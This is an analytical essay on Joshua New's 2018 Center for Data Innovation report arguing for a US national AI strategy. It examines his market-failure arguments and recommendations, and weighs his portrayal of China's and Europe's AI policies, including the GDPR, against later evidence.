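# Joshua New's case for a United States national AI strategy (2018)

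## What is the report, and why did it say the United States needed a strategy?

A national AI strategy is a government-wide plan, with funding and assigned tasks, to advance the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) in a country. Canada launched one in March 2017 and China that July. France and the United Kingdom followed in the spring of 2018, but the United States still had none. On 4 December 2018 the Center for Data Innovation (the Center), a think tank in Washington, published *Why the United States Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* by Joshua New, its senior policy analyst. New (2018) argued that the country led the world in AI but could lose that lead unless the federal government actively supported the technology. He made 40 recommendations to Congress and the administration.

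The Center for Data Innovation is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit technology policy institute. The Center's supporters include corporations, according to its *About the Center*. ITIF names donors who gave it more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, and in mid-2026 its *Our Supporters* included Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic. That list doesn't establish who funded ITIF in 2018, but it shows that the institute draws on companies with a direct stake in privacy law and antitrust, two subjects on which New took firm positions. ITIF's *Joshua New* lists him as a former analyst with publications up to November 2019. He later worked at IBM as a technology policy executive, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's speaker biography, *Joshua New*.

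### Federal AI policy in late 2018

By 2018, the federal government had been studying AI for two years. In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held five workshops, asked the public for comments and, in October, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. That month NITRD, a federal subcommittee that coordinates computing research across agencies, issued an AI research and development plan with seven strategies, including shared public datasets for training and testing. In December the White House published a report on automation and the economy.

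The Trump administration held a summit with technology companies in May 2018. The summit produced no new policies, but it established a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to advise the White House and improve the coordination of federal research. In September, NITRD asked for comments on an update to its 2016 plan. New considered the 2016 plan the most substantive federal effort to date, but noted that it did not direct policy, funding or regulation.

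Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had committed $2 billion to a campaign called "AI Next". But New argued that the government lacked a plan for assigning tasks and budgets across agencies.

Others agreed with New that the United States had no national AI strategy, and he was right about that, though whether it mattered was still an open question. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank on defence policy, put the country behind many others in *Congress Can Help the United States Lead in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published six days after New's report. A month later, in *How Congress can help ensure US leadership in artificial intelligence* (2019), CNAS counted over a dozen nations and international organisations with published strategies. Representative John Delaney, a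 Maryland Democrat who co-chaired the Congressional AI Caucus and had introduced a bill on AI in December 2017, called the lack of an American strategy "a huge problem" in Bloomberg Law's *Tech on the Hill with Rep. John Delaney*.

### The premises

New begins by claiming that AI is an emerging general-purpose technology, one that can raise productivity in most industries, as electricity did. He cites estimates from two consulting firms. PwC expected AI to add up to 14 percent to global GDP by 2030, and Accenture estimated that by 2035 AI could raise American labour productivity by 35 percent and annual growth in output from 2.6 to 4.6 percent. A few months earlier, New and Cianciolo (2018) had given a slightly higher figure in *Why the U.S. Could Fall Behind in the Global AI Race*, a commentary for *Fortune*, which said the winner of the race could double its growth rate. All these figures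 are estimates of what AI might do, and none isolates what a government plan would add.

New also argues that companies that build AI will grow, but that the main beneficiaries will be the organisations that use it in their own work, from agriculture to financial services. If he is right, a country could have the best AI laboratories in the world and still fall behind because its factories and public agencies are slow to adopt the technology. Silicon Valley's success would therefore not be enough to reassure Congress.

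The last premise is that the American lead is not secure. New cites a falling share of world AI investment, flat federal research spending and an *Economist* study of readiness for automation that ranked the United States ninth of 25 countries. He counts innovation-friendly regulation among the country's unique advantages, but argues that American firms' rise to dominate the Internet economy under light-touch policy was a special case, because virtually no competitor took the Internet seriously at first. Many governments, he says, now regard AI as the central technology of the next era and do not want to repeat that mistake.

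New gives three reasons for a strategy: competitiveness, defence and market failures. The competitiveness case largely repeats the earlier point that the US lead in AI is insecure. The defence case rests on a change in who drives innovation in information technology. The Department of Defense did in the 1950s and into the 1960s, but by 2018 private companies did, so the military would have to buy much of its best AI from commercial suppliers. New thinks buying it from adversaries would be extremely risky, so the country needs a strong AI industry at home. The military argument therefore depends on the economic one. New does not consider buying from allies.

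### Four market failures

A market failure occurs when private firms, each acting in its own interest, invest or share less than would be best for society. New argues that four such failures are why a rich and busy AI industry would still need help.

One concerns skills and research, which New calls public goods. A company can spend years training a new hire who then leaves for a competitor. The country keeps the skill but the company loses it, so companies train too little. They also underinvest in research, because they cannot capture all of its benefits. The federal NITRD program had already written in its 2016 plan, in a passage New quotes, that industry would probably neglect some important areas of AI research.

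New also thinks companies and agencies will put off AI until somebody else has proved it, a pattern known as the "penguin effect" or excess inertia. In a group of hungry penguins, none wants to be first into the water, where a predator may be waiting, and if all of them hold back the whole group may starve. New takes the image from a book on standards in information networks, where each user gains when others join, so everybody can lose by waiting. The comparison fits AI less well, because a bank's fraud-detection software works whether or not other banks buy it. Some of the delay New describes may simply be prudence about an unproven product. It becomes a market failure only if the first buyers would teach the rest something valuable and get nothing for it.

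New uses self-driving cars as his example of externalities, benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Widespread use of these cars could sharply reduce deaths, property damage and congestion, but he writes that no single developer could expect to capture enough of that value to recoup its costs. This claim is too strong. In *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, a Brookings Institution report, West and Allen (2018) cited research that counted over $80 billion of investment in autonomous vehicle technology between August 2014 and June 2017. Investors on that scale evidently expected to get their money back. Firms may still invest less than the full social benefit would justify, but New gives no amounts to support that weaker claim.

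The remaining failure is a collective action problem over data. Every organisation might be better off if all of them shared their data, but each has reasons to keep its own. New's fullest example is health care. Hospitals and software vendors gain when patients and customers cannot easily take their records elsewhere, and researchers keep datasets private to get more publications from them. Even organisations that want to share may lack a way to protect sensitive data, and New doubts that they will create one without a coordinating body such as a government agency. I don't find the gap in logic here that I found in the cars example, but the argument is in some tension with his later defence of large data holders against antitrust action, where he writes that data "remains available to others".

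New gives examples of all four failures but rarely measures them. He partly does so for research, where he later cites good proposals that federal funders could not afford.

### Abdication, regulation, facilitation

New sorts government policy on AI into abdication, regulation and facilitation. Under abdication, a government leaves AI to the market because it thinks market failures are minor and fears clumsy intervention more. New puts the United States in this group. Under regulation, a government concentrates on constraining the technology and preventing harm, which he sees mainly in Europe. Under facilitation, a government actively supports AI's development and use. New prefers this approach but warns that an overzealous version, such as China's, can back the wrong firms or shut out foreign competition. He thinks an ideal strategy would mix all three.

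New's example of the view that government should leave AI to the private sector is an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee. The aide had told a reporter for National Journal's *Why Won’t Congress Craft a National AI Strategy?* that private companies were already investing heavily, that "the horse has already left the barn", and that government intervention could constrain the technology. New replies that regulation might indeed constrain AI, but that this is no argument against policies that support it. The reply is sound, but it doesn't address the aide's point about private investment, and for that New needs his argument about market failures. He could also have noted, as the article does, that the same lawmakers were moving quickly on a national initiative for quantum computing, so they had no general objection to national technology initiatives.

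New criticizes advocates of regulation more harshly than advocates of abdication. He writes that they give as little attention to market failures as advocates of abdication do, and do not care whether the United States leads in AI. As an example, he cites *Why the government must help shape the future of AI*, a September 2018 Brookings policy brief by William Galston, whose closing sentence calls for "an ethically aware system of regulation for AI".

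The brief supports New in one respect. Galston discusses facial recognition, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, and asks for neither research money nor wider access to data. But he does base his argument on a market failure. Drawing on Brad Smith of Microsoft, he warns that voluntary standards tend to collapse because each company has a powerful incentive to abandon them, so only law can protect the firms that behave well. This is a collective action problem, similar to the reluctance to share data that New describes. Galston also considers foreign rivals, writing that if adversaries rush to deploy autonomous weapons, the United States may have no choice but to respond.

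West and Allen, writing for the same institution five months earlier, are harder for New to account for. They want human oversight of AI systems, serious treatment of bias complaints and penalties for malicious use. Yet the first two of their nine recommendations are better data access for researchers and more government money for unclassified AI research. Much like New, they also criticise European data rules and prefer broad principles to regulating specific algorithms. People who wanted both safeguards and public investment were not hard to find in 2018. New acknowledges that governments combine the approaches, but he describes the advocates as if none of them did.

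### Why one strategy?

Even if New is right about all four market failures, it does not follow that the country needed a single national strategy. Grants could address underinvestment in research, and a federal agency could counter the penguin effect by being a large early customer. Safer roads might justify a subsidy, and a trusted go-between might help with hoarded data. Congress could address any one of these problems in an ordinary bill without addressing the others.

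In *U.S. Must Adopt National AI Strategy, New Report Warns* (2018), ITIF's press release for the report, New asserted that federal support "will be best done through a comprehensive national strategy". In his main argument for a strategy, he never compares it with a set of separate measures. He writes that the mechanism for creating a strategy "matters little" so long as the strategy includes his provisions, which makes it seem like no more than those provisions combined.

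New makes the points needed for a better argument for a single plan, but he doesn't connect them. A firm needs data, skills and research together, so support for one may achieve little while the others are scarce. Policies can also cancel each other out, and he warns that new privacy rules could easily undermine a strategy. These are reasons for somebody to consider AI policy as a whole, but it is less clear whether that takes a national strategy or a stronger Select Committee. New argues that better coordination of research is not enough without more money, but Congress can appropriate money without a strategy too.

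Evidence from other countries was also inconclusive, because none of the national strategies New describes was two years old. He could show that rivals had plans, but it was too early to show that the plans worked.

In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) distinguish plans for AI technology from a comprehensive national strategy for the wider AI transition, and offer six archetypes of such a strategy. By their standard, New wrote mostly a technology plan, which sets one goal and compares no alternative strategies.

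### The six goals

New groups his recommendations under six goals, and spreads them unevenly.

| Goal | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Support key inputs to AI | 14: data 7, talent 4, research 3 |
| Speed up government use of AI | 14, of which 9 on defence |
| Spur development and adoption in industry | 3 |
| Support digital free trade | 2 |
| Foster innovation-friendly regulation | 6 |
| Help workers displaced by AI | 1 |

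New makes more recommendations about defence than about industry, trade and displaced workers combined. This is odd because he argues that most of the gains come from adoption across the whole economy, although he does expect government use of AI to lead private firms to adopt it too.

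## What did the report recommend, and on what evidence?

### Research funding

New rarely gives a dollar figure for his recommendations, but he does for research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research in computer science, spent $122 million on core AI research in 2017. It lacked the money to fund another $174 million of proposals that it had rated competitive or highly competitive. New asked Congress for at least $200 million more a year. An extra $200 million would have covered the rejected proposals with $26 million left over and brought the total to about $322 million.

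The Center for Data Innovation had used the same two figures that October in a filing to NITRD, *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018), which credits them to James Kurose, the head of NSF's computing directorate. Kurose's written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Game Changers* (2018), puts NSF's investment in AI at "over $100 million annually", which is consistent with those figures.

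This is better evidence than most funding requests offer, because reviewers had read the proposals and judged them worth funding. But NSF rejects most proposals in every field. It funds about one in four on average (House Science Committee, 2024), so chemists and geologists could probably have pointed to a similar backlog. New never compares AI with other fields that might have used the $200 million. He also argues that AI researchers are scarce and are leaving universities. If so, universities would have had trouble staffing some of the new grants.

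New recommended raising the rate of the Alternative Simplified Credit, a tax credit for companies' research, from 14 percent to 20 percent. The credit applies to a company's research spending above half its average for the previous three years, so a company that spends a steady $100 million a year would get $10 million instead of $7 million. His evidence is that the United States ranked 32nd in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for the generosity of its research tax credit. But the credit covers all kinds of research, and he doesn't estimate how much of the money would go to AI. ITIF had already argued for a larger credit in 2017, as part of corporate tax reform.

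New also objected to the National Robotics Initiative, an NSF programme that funded only robots that assist workers. He wanted agencies to fund AI that replaces workers on at least equal terms, because it "does more to boost productivity". He gives no source for this claim, and it isn't true in general. If a machine does a job only slightly more cheaply than a person, the economy gains only that small saving, while a tool that doubles what a worker can do may add far more. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the first kind "so-so" automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much. New cites one of their papers on another point but doesn't mention this problem. He could have defended equal treatment without the productivity claim by asking NSF to judge each proposal on its merits.

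### Data

The proposal that needed the least evidence was a law on open data, meaning government data that anyone can use in machine-readable form. Publishing it had been federal policy since 2013, but no statute required it, so a new administration could end the practice. New asked Congress to make the policy law and to pay for more timely and accurate data. He named no dataset that had disappeared, but a company has reason to hesitate before building a product on data that the government may stop publishing.

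He also wanted federal agencies to help build shared datasets for training and testing AI, and gave images of faces as an example. The Center for Data Innovation had explained the problem more fully in its October filing. Developers had trained facial recognition systems mostly on images of white men, so many systems did worse on women and minorities. A company could collect hundreds of thousands of more representative images, but it would have little reason to share them with competitors. IBM had just promised to publish a large set, which the Center welcomed but thought insufficient. New wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work with police forces and civil society groups to assemble a public one. He did not say where the images would come from or whether the people pictured would have to consent, which is an awkward omission because police would help build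 the database.

New recommended pilots of data trusts for data too sensitive to publish. In a data trust, several parties share data under an agreed framework of rights and duties. A hospital, a drug company and a university might use one to pool patient records without giving up control of them. New had no working trust to cite because the United Kingdom, where the idea came from, was still developing it, but a pilot is a reasonable request at that stage.

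New's position on private data is harder to defend. France's strategy proposed requiring companies to share certain datasets where the public interest was strong and the commercial harm small. New admired much of the French plan but rejected compulsion, and asked the government to "encourage" firms to share. Encouragement does not change the incentives to hoard data that he had described. In health care, providers and software vendors kept blocking the transfer of patient records even though this was illegal, so a request to share seems unlikely to work.

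New calls the remaining problem the "data divide". Some communities barely appear in the data from which AI systems learn, so the systems serve them badly. He attributes this partly to the cost of collecting representative data and partly to developers who don't know that their data has gaps. He asked federal agencies to collect more data on hard-to-reach groups, which addresses the cost. He suggested educational materials from NIST for private companies, but these would help only the developers who didn't know about the gaps.

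### Skilled workers

New collected a lot of evidence that AI skills were scarce, and the best of it concerns pay. In 2014 the median postdoctoral researcher in computer science earned $55,000 at a university and $110,000 in the private sector. The share of new computer science PhDs who went to companies rose from 38 percent in 2005 to 58 percent in 2015. Other figures are less impressive than he suggests. For instance, jobs in data science and analytics stayed open for 45 days, only five days longer than average.

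New's main remedy was a set of NSF fellowships, but he describes them in two ways. In the list of recommendations at the front, they go to at least 1,000 computer science students "annually". In the body, they pay for at least 1,000 citizens or permanent residents to earn a PhD, with no mention of a yearly intake. If a doctorate takes five years, the first version supports about 5,000 people at a time and the second perhaps 1,000. The British programme he took as a model, with at least 1,000 PhD students by 2025, is closer to the second. The first version might have run short of candidates. By New's figures, about 45,800 of some 58,000 computer science graduate students in 2015 came from abroad, leaving roughly 12,000 domestic students across all graduate levels.

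He also proposed five-year awards for up to 1,000 AI academics who agreed to stay in universities, again without giving an amount. Closing the median pay gap for postdocs would cost about $55 million a year. That might keep a young researcher, but probably not professors like the four renowned AI researchers he describes, who had left Stanford or taken leave. In October, the Center for Data Innovation had asked for "early-career" awards, a sensible limit that New dropped. Under either version, some of the money would go to people who had no plans to leave.

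New's third remedy was a higher cap on H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreigners. Here he used the wrong numbers. He writes that 348,669 people applied in 2015 and that the government approved only 275,317. His source, USCIS's *Report on H-1B Petitions* (2016), the immigration agency's annual report to Congress, counts petitions from employers and not people. The total includes extensions, changes of employer and amendments:

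- 50,873 of the petitions asked for a second or later extension for somebody who already had the visa.
- 29,572 amended an earlier petition without extending the worker's stay.
- 18,136 came from universities and colleges, which the cap does not cover.

The two totals do not even describe the same petitions, since 37,416 of the approvals went to petitions from earlier years.

In April 2015, employers entered nearly 233,000 petitions in the annual lottery for 85,000 capped places, according to BAL's *USCIS* (2015), a news item from an immigration law firm. USCIS sent back the roughly 148,000 unsuccessful petitions. Its annual total probably excludes them, since it recorded only 176,042 petitions of every kind from April to June. The gap between New's two figures is about 73,000, so the cap turned away roughly twice as many petitions as his numbers suggest. Some were duplicates, since several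 employers could file for the same person. Even so, New could have made a stronger case than he did, though he lacked a reason to think that a higher general cap would bring in AI specialists in particular.

### Displaced workers

For people who lose their jobs to AI, New recommends only that Congress and the administration adopt the reforms in a February 2018 ITIF report on worker training, none of which he describes. He says much more about public opinion, citing a 2017 Pew survey in which 85 percent of Americans said they would support limiting automation to dangerous jobs if machines could do most human work. He worries that fear of automation will lead to a tax on it or a universal basic income, both of which he considers bad for growth. Helping workers is therefore partly a way to keep public opposition from slowing the adoption of AI.

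New expects AI to raise the rate of job displacement "modestly". Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that technology could eliminate 47 percent of American jobs over 20 years. New thinks this is far too high because their count includes jobs with little chance of automation, such as barbers, fashion models and school bus drivers. School bus drivers are an odd example, since he also expects self-driving cars to become ubiquitous. He prefers estimates for American job losses over 15 years of about 15 percent from the OECD and 20 percent from ITIF. Spread evenly, a 20 percent loss is about 1.3 percent of jobs a year, which one could fairly call modest in a large labour market. The losses would feel larger if they came all at once or in a few towns.

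New also treats unlike forecasts as if they measured the same thing. He says that 15 percent of jobs "will be lost" and cites no OECD document. Hurd and Kelly (2018), in *Rise of the Machines*, a white paper by the leaders of the House subcommittee on information technology, report an OECD finding that about 14 percent of jobs in member countries have a high risk of automation. A job at risk may survive, as New implies when he argues that machines usually take over only some of a job's tasks. He also takes figures from the McKinsey Global Institute that range from 20 percent of jobs in Britain to 26 percent in Japan. Hurd and Kelly take a more alarming figure from the same McKinsey report, that up to a third of workers in the United States might need to find new occupations. That is an upper limit, but it is about the country for which New was writing. All these forecasts extend into the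 2030s or close to them, so it is too early to say which was most accurate.

### Government as an early user

New thought that federal agencies could break the "penguin effect" by trying AI before others were willing to. A large agency that used AI across its operations would show other organisations that the technology worked, and would give sellers a big customer, letting them spread their costs over more sales. Hurd and Kelly describe a small example at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. Its contract officers had to read dozens of pages across several computer systems to check each new offer from a vendor, and a pilot project automated part of that work.

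Many agencies were far from this. A former chief data officer at the agency that runs Medicare told an interviewer that if you mentioned AI there, "they might think you were talking about Allen Iverson", the basketball player. New blames old computer systems, tight budgets for new equipment, caution, and salaries too low to attract specialists.

New gives one case as evidence that others would follow the government. After the Obama administration adopted its open data policy in 2013, many states, cities and counties adopted their own. This shows governments following another government, but his argument also needed an example of private firms buying a technology because an agency had used it first, and he gives none. An agency can also put people off a technology if its project fails in public.

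Although this goal has 14 recommendations, its remedies have little substance. New asks Congress to give agencies "venture capital funds" for AI pilots, with little more detail, and does not state an amount or say who would choose the projects. New also suggests that the health and transportation departments copy the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which helped military teams use AI.

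New is more persuasive on particular industries, where agencies already have influence as regulators, funders and buyers. He wanted each agency to write an AI strategy for the sector it oversees. The Department of Transportation had begun this with its guidance on automated vehicles, which told states and manufacturers what to expect. He also proposed research institutes shared by companies, universities and agencies, modeled on the Manufacturing USA network. States would compete for money to develop their AI industries. He reports no results from the existing institutes, so a reader cannot tell whether the model was worth copying.

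### Defence

New considers purchasing the largest obstacle to military AI. Citing the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), he reports that the Pentagon's standard process took an average of 91 months, or more than seven and a half years. He does not say what the Pentagon was buying. If the average includes ships and aircraft, it is a poor guide to how long software takes. He adds that in a federal audit, all 12 companies that had decided against working with the Pentagon blamed the laborious process, but companies that had made that decision were likely to have complaints. He advised simplifying the rules and, in the meantime, making more use of a special contracting power that already let the Pentagon avoid them.

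He also wanted a separate budget line for AI. The Pentagon labeled its spending by area, such as "ground robotics", but had no label for AI, so nobody could easily say how much it spent on AI. A new label would be cheap and useful, but it would not solve the problem he describes, because much military AI is part of larger projects and the money for it would probably stay under those projects' labels.

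The most contentious recommendation is that Congress and the administration reject a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. By April 2018, 26 countries had endorsed a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Supporters, including the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, argue that no machine should decide to kill a person. They doubt that such weapons could reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and ask who would answer for an unlawful killing when nobody had chosen the target. Joshua New calls ethical debate appropriate but answers none of these points. He argues instead that opposition to military AI will slow the technology and that adversaries will ignore such scruples.

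New gives the example of a fully autonomous tank, which he says would share much of its software with an autonomous transport vehicle. That is probably true, but a ban on the weapon would not forbid the transport vehicle. His claim about adversaries has more support, since Hurd and Kelly also expected Russia and China to accept fewer limits on AI in war. But New lists only Russia, not China, as an opponent of a ban, alongside France, Israel, Britain and the United States.

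New also suggests that critics overlook the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons. A few pages earlier, he argued that a policy alone was not enough for open data because the next administration could abandon it. Supporters of a ban could make the same objection to the Pentagon's policy.

### Regulation

New recommended "algorithmic accountability" instead of new rules for AI. Under this principle, an algorithm's operator, meaning whoever deploys it, must be able to check that it works as intended and to find and correct harmful results. The principle would matter mainly after harm had occurred. If a company's algorithm broke an existing law and caused serious harm, a regulator would ask whether the company had tested the system properly, and then whether it could have spotted and repaired the damage. The regulator would reduce the penalty for a company that had taken such care.

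New wanted Congress to reject both a regulator just for algorithms and general requirements that companies disclose or explain how their algorithms work. He argued that disclosure would help competitors copy software and would hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. It might also reveal little. The Center for Data Innovation's filing cites Deep Patient, a system at a New York hospital that predicted disease better than other methods, although its developers could not explain how.

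New relies heavily on the idea that companies already have reasons to avoid biased AI, because a bank that turns away good borrowers loses money. To show that people are biased too, he cites research that employers reject qualified applicants with African-American-sounding names and that taxi drivers pass by customers because of their race. This evidence weakens his argument, because those employers and drivers discriminate even though they also lose by it. In addition, a regulator can punish an unlawful decision only after somebody notices it, and a rejected applicant who knows nothing about the algorithm may have no reason to complain.

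New accepts stricter rules where market pressure is weak. A court loses nothing when an algorithm unfairly denies somebody parole, and the prisoner cannot go to a competing court. New therefore thinks it would be appropriate to require open-source code for algorithms that influence judicial decisions. He would also let lawmakers require public agencies to assess an algorithm's likely effects before using it for important decisions, such as who receives benefits. Hurd and Kelly went a little further and wanted the algorithms to be "accountable and inspectable" whenever any government body uses them to make consequential decisions about people.

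The other regulatory recommendations protect access to data. New asked antitrust officials not to treat a large collection of data as in itself a threat to competition, any more than they would a car company's expensive factory. He wanted trade negotiators to resist foreign limits on moving data across borders, and Congress to reject privacy rules modelled on Europe's.

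## How did the report portray China and Europe, and has the portrayal held up?

New treats China as America's main rival in AI and Europe mostly as a warning about regulation. He was right that China would be the main competitor, but his evidence that the American lead was slipping was weak. He also overlooked chips, which have probably held China back more than anything he discussed.

### China's plan

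In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives targets for three dates:

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over ¥150 billion | over ¥1 trillion |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies | over ¥400 billion | over ¥5 trillion |
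| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over ¥1 trillion | over ¥10 trillion |

New rightly calls China's plan mainly a statement of intent, but he misreads its numbers. To show that other countries are raising research spending faster than the United States, he cites planned growth in China's AI industries of $22.15 billion by 2020 and $59.07 billion by 2025. These are the plan's targets for the size of the industry (¥150 billion and ¥400 billion) converted into dollars, not targets for research spending.

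He also leaves out the plan's frank account of China's weaknesses. According to DigiChina's translation, the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers.

### China's three advantages

New argues that China has three advantages over the United States: private firms follow the government's lead, few rules limit the collection of personal data, and China steals technology from foreign companies.

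As evidence of state direction, New notes that about 68 percent of China's 2.73 million private companies had Communist Party cells at the end of 2016. But a party cell in a company doesn't prove that the party chose its AI projects. China's 2017 plan gives companies the main role in choosing technologies, though practice may differ. New also warns that China may back the wrong firms. He therefore treats state direction as both a strength and a danger, without saying which he expects to matter more.

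New argues that facial recognition, drones, the monitoring of messaging apps and the "social credit system" give China huge amounts of personal data that American firms would struggle to get. The Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, a 2019 comparison of China, the European Union and the United States, also ranked China first for data. But surveillance footage mainly helps systems that recognise people and objects. The language models that dominated AI in the 2020s learned mostly from text, much of it on the public Internet, where American companies could collect it too. China also adopted a personal data law in 2021 that resembles Europe's in many ways, although it restrains companies much more than the state.

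New concludes that it is "safe to assume" China will steal American AI, citing 2018 reports by the US Trade Representative and the European Commission that describe forced technology transfer and stolen trade secrets. These complaints were serious, but Chinese researchers often had no need to steal. The Center for Data Innovation explained a year later that they could quickly reproduce foreign algorithms because AI researchers publish the details online.

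### Was the American lead slipping?

New writes that the United States received 66 percent of global AI investment in 2016 and China 17 percent, but that in 2017 China received 48 percent of investment in AI startups and the United States 38 percent.

Some of the apparent 28-point fall in the American share from 2016 to 2017 may be due to different counting methods. The 2016 figures are McKinsey's, and Constellation Research's *McKinsey’s State Of Machine Learning And AI, 2017* (2017) describes them as shares of all AI investment. The 2017 figures come from the data firm CB Insights, which counted only money that startups raised. An earlier CB Insights count, quoted in AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, also left out startups that focused on robot hardware.

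The mismatch led New to understate China's rise. CB Insights put China's share of startup funding at 11.3 percent in 2016, according to Ouyang's (2018) *China Daily* article, *Nation takes big strides in funding AI firms*. Measured consistently, China's share more than quadrupled in a year.

But the jump did not last. Even for 2017, other estimates put the two countries closer together. South China Morning Post's *China is home to more than half of world’s top AI unicorns* cites a count of $4.9 billion for Chinese startups and $4.4 billion for American ones. The Center for Data Innovation estimated that Chinese startups raised $8.1 billion in 2017 and American startups $6.2 billion, but that in 2018 the Americans raised $10.7 billion and the Chinese $5.4 billion. By 2019 the Americans led by $14.3 billion to $5.6 billion, according to the Center's update, *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro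 and McLaughlin, 2021). New could not have had full figures for 2018 when he published in December of that year, but he could have warned readers not to treat a single year as a trend.

New also writes that China published six times as many patents on AI and deep learning as the United States in 2017, but a count doesn't measure quality. The Center for Data Innovation itself later called many Chinese patents relatively poor. Applicants who first filed an AI patent in China later filed it elsewhere only 4 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those who first filed in the United States. Filing abroad costs money, so companies usually do it only for inventions they think are worth protecting there. American patents are still more influential. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, a newsletter's summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports that they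 receive more than half of all citations from later AI patents.

New also repeats a February 2018 warning from the National Science Board that, on current trends, China would overtake the United States in total research spending by the end of that year. It didn't, and the United States was still ahead in 2021, according to the board's later figures.

New's evidence on talent is stronger. The share of Chinese students who returned home after studying abroad rose from just over one in ten in 2002 to just under eight in ten in 2017. The figures cover students in every subject, not only AI, but the 15-year rise gives a country that relies on foreign graduate students reason to worry.

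### France, Britain and the European Union

Joshua New profiles eight foreign competitors, including Taiwan, but gives the European Union no profile of its own. He mentions the EU's goal of raising public and private spending on AI research from €4–5 billion in 2017 to €20 billion by 2020. The European Commission planned to supply €1.5 billion through its research programme. Most of the money would have to come from national governments and companies, which had not necessarily agreed to spend it.

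France planned to invest €1.5 billion over five years. New faults its strategy for not explaining how the country would get organisations to use AI, but he praises its ideas about data. Researchers could train driverless cars on footage from motorway cameras, for example, and energy companies could use smart meters to manage peaks in demand. Britain had published the AI Sector Deal, which New calls an "extensive industrial strategy", in April 2018. Germany had announced €3 billion for research through 2025.

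These profiles fit poorly with his claim that many policymakers in some countries, "particularly in Europe", see AI as a threat. His examples are Britain's interest in "ethical AI" and France's wish to guarantee human responsibility for AI. Yet both governments were also funding research and trying to open up data, as he wanted Washington to do.

### The argument about the GDPR

New sees the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, as Europe's main handicap. He thinks it constrains every European AI strategy, and he objects to its rules that companies must get people's consent before collecting their data, must erase it on request, and cannot reuse it for a new purpose. In their *Fortune* commentary, New and Cianciolo also object to a right to "meaningful information" about certain automated decisions. They argue that more accurate algorithms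 are often harder to explain, so a company might have to use a worse algorithm or go back to human decisions.

New overstates how strict Europe's rules on consent and reuse are. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Others include a contract and a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not outweigh. The law also allows reuse for compatible purposes and makes exceptions for research and statistics. New himself describes France's plan to use a public-interest exception.

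New's technical argument about erasure is mostly wrong. He writes that AI systems that learn without outside help must "remember" all their training data, so erasing some of it could make a system less accurate or even break it. In most modern AI, training adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model's outputs fit the data. The trained model then runs on those parameters alone. Anyone can download a model whose developer has published its parameters and run it without the training data. Some simpler methods do keep their training data, such as nearest-neighbour systems, which classify a new case by looking up similar old ones. Even there, losing one person's record would rarely matter.

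A more serious difficulty is that large models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them. Someone who asks a company to erase their personal information may reasonably expect it to disappear from the model too, but the surest way to remove it is to retrain the model without it, which is very expensive for a large model. This is almost the reverse of the problem New describes, because the information may remain in the model after the company has deleted the original.

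Defenders of the GDPR argue that people have a right to control their personal data. They also defend the law on economic grounds, because it replaced differing national rules with a single set. It applies to American and Chinese companies that serve Europeans, so European firms don't face it alone in their home market. People may also share data more willingly if they trust the rules. New accepts part of this argument. He worries that distrust will reduce demand for AI, and cites a survey in which 76 percent of Americans would not want to apply for a job where a computer program made the hiring decision.

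New claims that the law harms European AI firms and does little for consumers, citing a paper that the Center published two months before the law took effect. Later research supports the claim about firms better than the claim about consumers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that the number of new ones fell by half. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) found that European firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable American firms as a result of the law. Both results show real harm, but neither measures how much privacy people gained, and reducing data storage was part of the law's purpose.

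It is much harder to blame the GDPR for Europe's weakness in AI. The Center for Data Innovation found that American AI startups raised more in 2016 than European ones did from 2016 through 2018, so the gap was already large before the law took effect. European funding also rose afterwards. Castro and McLaughlin report that European AI firms raised more in 2019 than in the previous two years combined, and that their funding grew from 13 percent of the American level in 2016 to 22 percent in 2019. It might have grown faster without the GDPR, but a shortage of large investments looks like the more important problem. Only 1 percent of European deals in 2018 were Series C rounds, which finance established startups, compared with 5 percent in the United States and 6 percent in China.

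The European Commission has since moved somewhat closer to New's position. In November 2025 it proposed changing the GDPR to make clear that companies may rely on legitimate interest when they use personal data to develop AI. The change needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

### The three powers since 2018

The Center for Data Innovation's 2019 comparison divided 100 points among the United States (44.2), China (32.3) and the European Union (23.5). The United States led in talent, research, business development and hardware, and China led in data and adoption. The European Union led in no category, although it had more AI researchers than either of the others. Adjusting for workforce size widened the American lead and moved China to third place.

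The Center chose the weights itself, so the exact scores mean little, but they do not show the slipping American lead that New had described months earlier. In the 2021 update, Castro and McLaughlin gave the United States 44.6 points, China 32.0 and the European Union 23.3. China had gained on the United States in more than half of the measures they updated, and they expected China to close the gap eventually unless American policy changed.

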